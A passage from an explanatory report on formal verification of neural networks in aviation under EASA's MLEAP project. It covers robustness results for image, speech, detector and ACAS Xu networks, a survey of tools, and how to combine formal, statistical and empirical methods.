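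The streak results are much better because few pixels change. For half the images, the pixels on the streak can take any value from black to white without changing the network's answer. This is a strong result, but it covers only the streak that the consortium modelled, while the operating conditions allow any number of streaks anywhere in the image. Results also differ widely between the two classes, with 68% of images proved stable in one and 25% in the other at full intensity. The consortium attributes this difference to inadequate training, though looser approximations for one class could have the same effect.

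Saimple also analysed a heart rhythm classifier. The consortium described more than two thirds of the recordings in one class as "unstable" under the larger of two disturbances, although a failed proof by abstract interpretation does not establish instability. The results were still useful because several of the recordings turned out to be mislabelled.

Object detectors are much harder to verify. Saimple took 15 to 75 minutes per image to analyse a small version of the YOLOv3 detector, using images of 640 by 640 pixels with noise on 1% to 15% of their area. The detector computes millions of candidate boxes and hides nearly all of them, so the output files reached hundreds of gigabytes before filtering.

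The aviation test used YOLOv5, the network that looks for aircraft damage. The consortium says this network has more than 21 million parameters, three times the figure it used to calculate generalisation bounds. To save computing time, the consortium replaced the network's smooth activation function, SiLU, with LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines. After this change, average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 52% to 80% on one damage class and fell from 67% to 15% on the other. The proofs therefore apply to a substantially different model from the one in the application.

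The consortium picked 48 test images containing 105 boxes, of which the model classified 61 correctly. It let pixel values change by about 1 in an area slightly larger than each box. Every box the model found stayed stable, including the wrongly classified ones. Each analysis took around 30 minutes. Larger disturbances gave no meaningful results because the approximation became too loose.

The consortium lists the ranges that Saimple calculated for one photograph. "Objectness" is the detector's score for whether a box contains any object.

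| Box | Class | Confidence in the class | Objectness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dent_al | 0.99727 to 0.99728 | 0.9296 to 0.9297 |
| 2 | dent_lb | 0.99739 to 0.99739 | 0.7836 to 0.7837 |
| 3 | dent_al | 0.99462 to 0.99468 | 0.4477 to 0.4616 |

The objectness range of box 3 is more than 100 times as wide as those of the other boxes. If the detector displayed only boxes that score above 0.45, the analysis could not guarantee that box 3 would stay on the screen. The relevance map also suggests that the detector based box 3 partly on pixels unrelated to the dent. An engineer could use such a warning, even though it proves nothing about the rest of the aircraft.

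For speech, the consortium added noise to a whole recording and checked whether the words "thank you" stayed in the transcript. They stayed at every level tested, up to 0.008 on the consortium's intensity scale, but the hardware couldn't support the tests needed to find the level at which they would disappear. The consortium calls the experiment a "world premiere" but concedes that the relevance maps can't yet be interpreted properly. The experiment used only a handful of recordings, far too few to support a claim about air traffic control.

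### ACAS Xu and the closed loop

ACAS Xu networks are small enough for exact methods. The consortium used nnenum to check ten standard properties, each covering a range of distances, angles and speeds. Seven properties held on every network they apply to. The tool found 35 counterexamples for property 2 and one each for properties 7 and 8. The consortium does not give running times.

These failures are violations of required properties, not collisions. Property 2 requires that doing nothing is never rated the worst of the possible advisories when the intruder is distant and much slower. Breaking it could lead to an unnecessary turn. Properties 7 and 8 apply when the aircraft have a large vertical separation. Property 7, for example, forbids strong turns in that situation.

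The consortium presents the runs as a success for reachability, but each one checks a single pass through a single network, so none follows an encounter as the drone turns and the system switches between networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the closed loop by dividing the situations into a grid and working backwards from collisions, and found the system unsafe.

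In one encounter, the intruder is almost directly behind the drone, and its bearing changes from 177° to −179° in one step. The real change is only about 4°, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other because the angle wraps around at ±180°. The distance between the two aircraft keeps falling, from about 4,200 feet to 1,800 feet eleven steps later. The wrap is a plausible cause of the near-collision, although the network advised the same weak right turn immediately before and after it. Anyone who verifies only single networks on separate ranges of angles could easily miss such a fault.

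### The tools and Numalis's interest in them

EASA had studied formal methods before MLEAP. Its *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a study that the agency and Collins Aerospace, an equipment manufacturer, published in April 2023. They applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for maintenance on the ground. They showed that the methods could provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but concluded that the tools needed to scale better. MLEAP extended the work to images, speech and collision avoidance, where scalability was again a limit.

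The consortium surveyed ten tools and found that most were academic. ERAN, for example, is hard to use on networks other than those it comes with, and nnenum handles only certain architectures. α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, performed very well in the 2021 international verification competition. The consortium rated Saimple and PyRAT, a tool from the French research organisation CEA, as the best at handling large networks, with tens of millions of parameters. It based its ratings on documentation and general knowledge of the tools, and did not test them against each other on the same network.

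Numalis, which led this part of MLEAP, sells Saimple. Galibert and colleagues disclose that, as of May 2024, it was also the editor of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 of the series is an overview, and Part 2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for formal methods. The series lists relevance as a property to check, whereas EASA, in its Concept Paper, asks for explainability. Saimple is the only tool in the survey that can analyse relevance formally.

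The experiments are more reassuring than the ratings because the consortium reports where Saimple failed and used other developers' tools for the crater and ACAS Xu results. LNE's participation is also reassuring, although *Projects Consortium*, published by Numalis, lists an earlier project in which LNE and Numalis verified networks for satellite images together. The best outside support is ForMuLA, in which EASA and Collins Aerospace reached a similar conclusion about scale before MLEAP finished.

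### Combining the methods

Galibert and colleagues compare formal methods with statistical methods, which calculate performance on test data, and empirical methods, which rely on field trials, benchmarks and expert judgement. In the table, bias is the error of the average model that a training procedure would produce, and variance is how much individual models differ from that average.

| Purpose | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
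|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained or installed model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Bias and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in corner cases | Specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Together with statistics |
| Relevance | Expert judgement | Not suitable | Together with empirical assessment |
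| Reachability | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large models | Needs people | By sampling | Locally |

The consortium labels this assessment "a priori", so it records its expectations rather than the experimental results. For instance, the YOLOv5 results support the "suitable" rating only for very small disturbances.

The consortium recommends combining the methods: statistics for the stability of the training algorithm (LM-11), formal methods for the stability of the trained model (LM-12), and statistics or expert-designed scenarios for robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13). This reasoning is sound because tests can find failures quickly but can't prove there are none, proofs cover only disturbances that someone can define mathematically, and experts may think of dangerous situations that neither would include. But the consortium did not measure how much better a combination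 works than a single method.

An Airbus team (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft part from 216 loads in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*. The team required that if each load changes by up to 5%, no predicted stress changes by more than 5%, or by more than 1 unit where the stress is 10 or less. They checked this around 1,000 test points in three stages, passing only the undecided points to the next stage.

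| Stage | Lightly trained network | Longer-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Search for adversarial inputs finds a counterexample | 442 points | 448 points |
| Fast, incomplete method proves stability | 554 points | 529 points |
| Solver proves stability | 4 points | 23 points |
| Total time | 16.6 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time with the solver alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

The verification gave a definite result for every point, which the crater experiment could not do. About 44% of the points were unstable, and longer training did not help. The networks have only about 77,000 weights, and the proofs hold only around the 1,000 points that the team chose.
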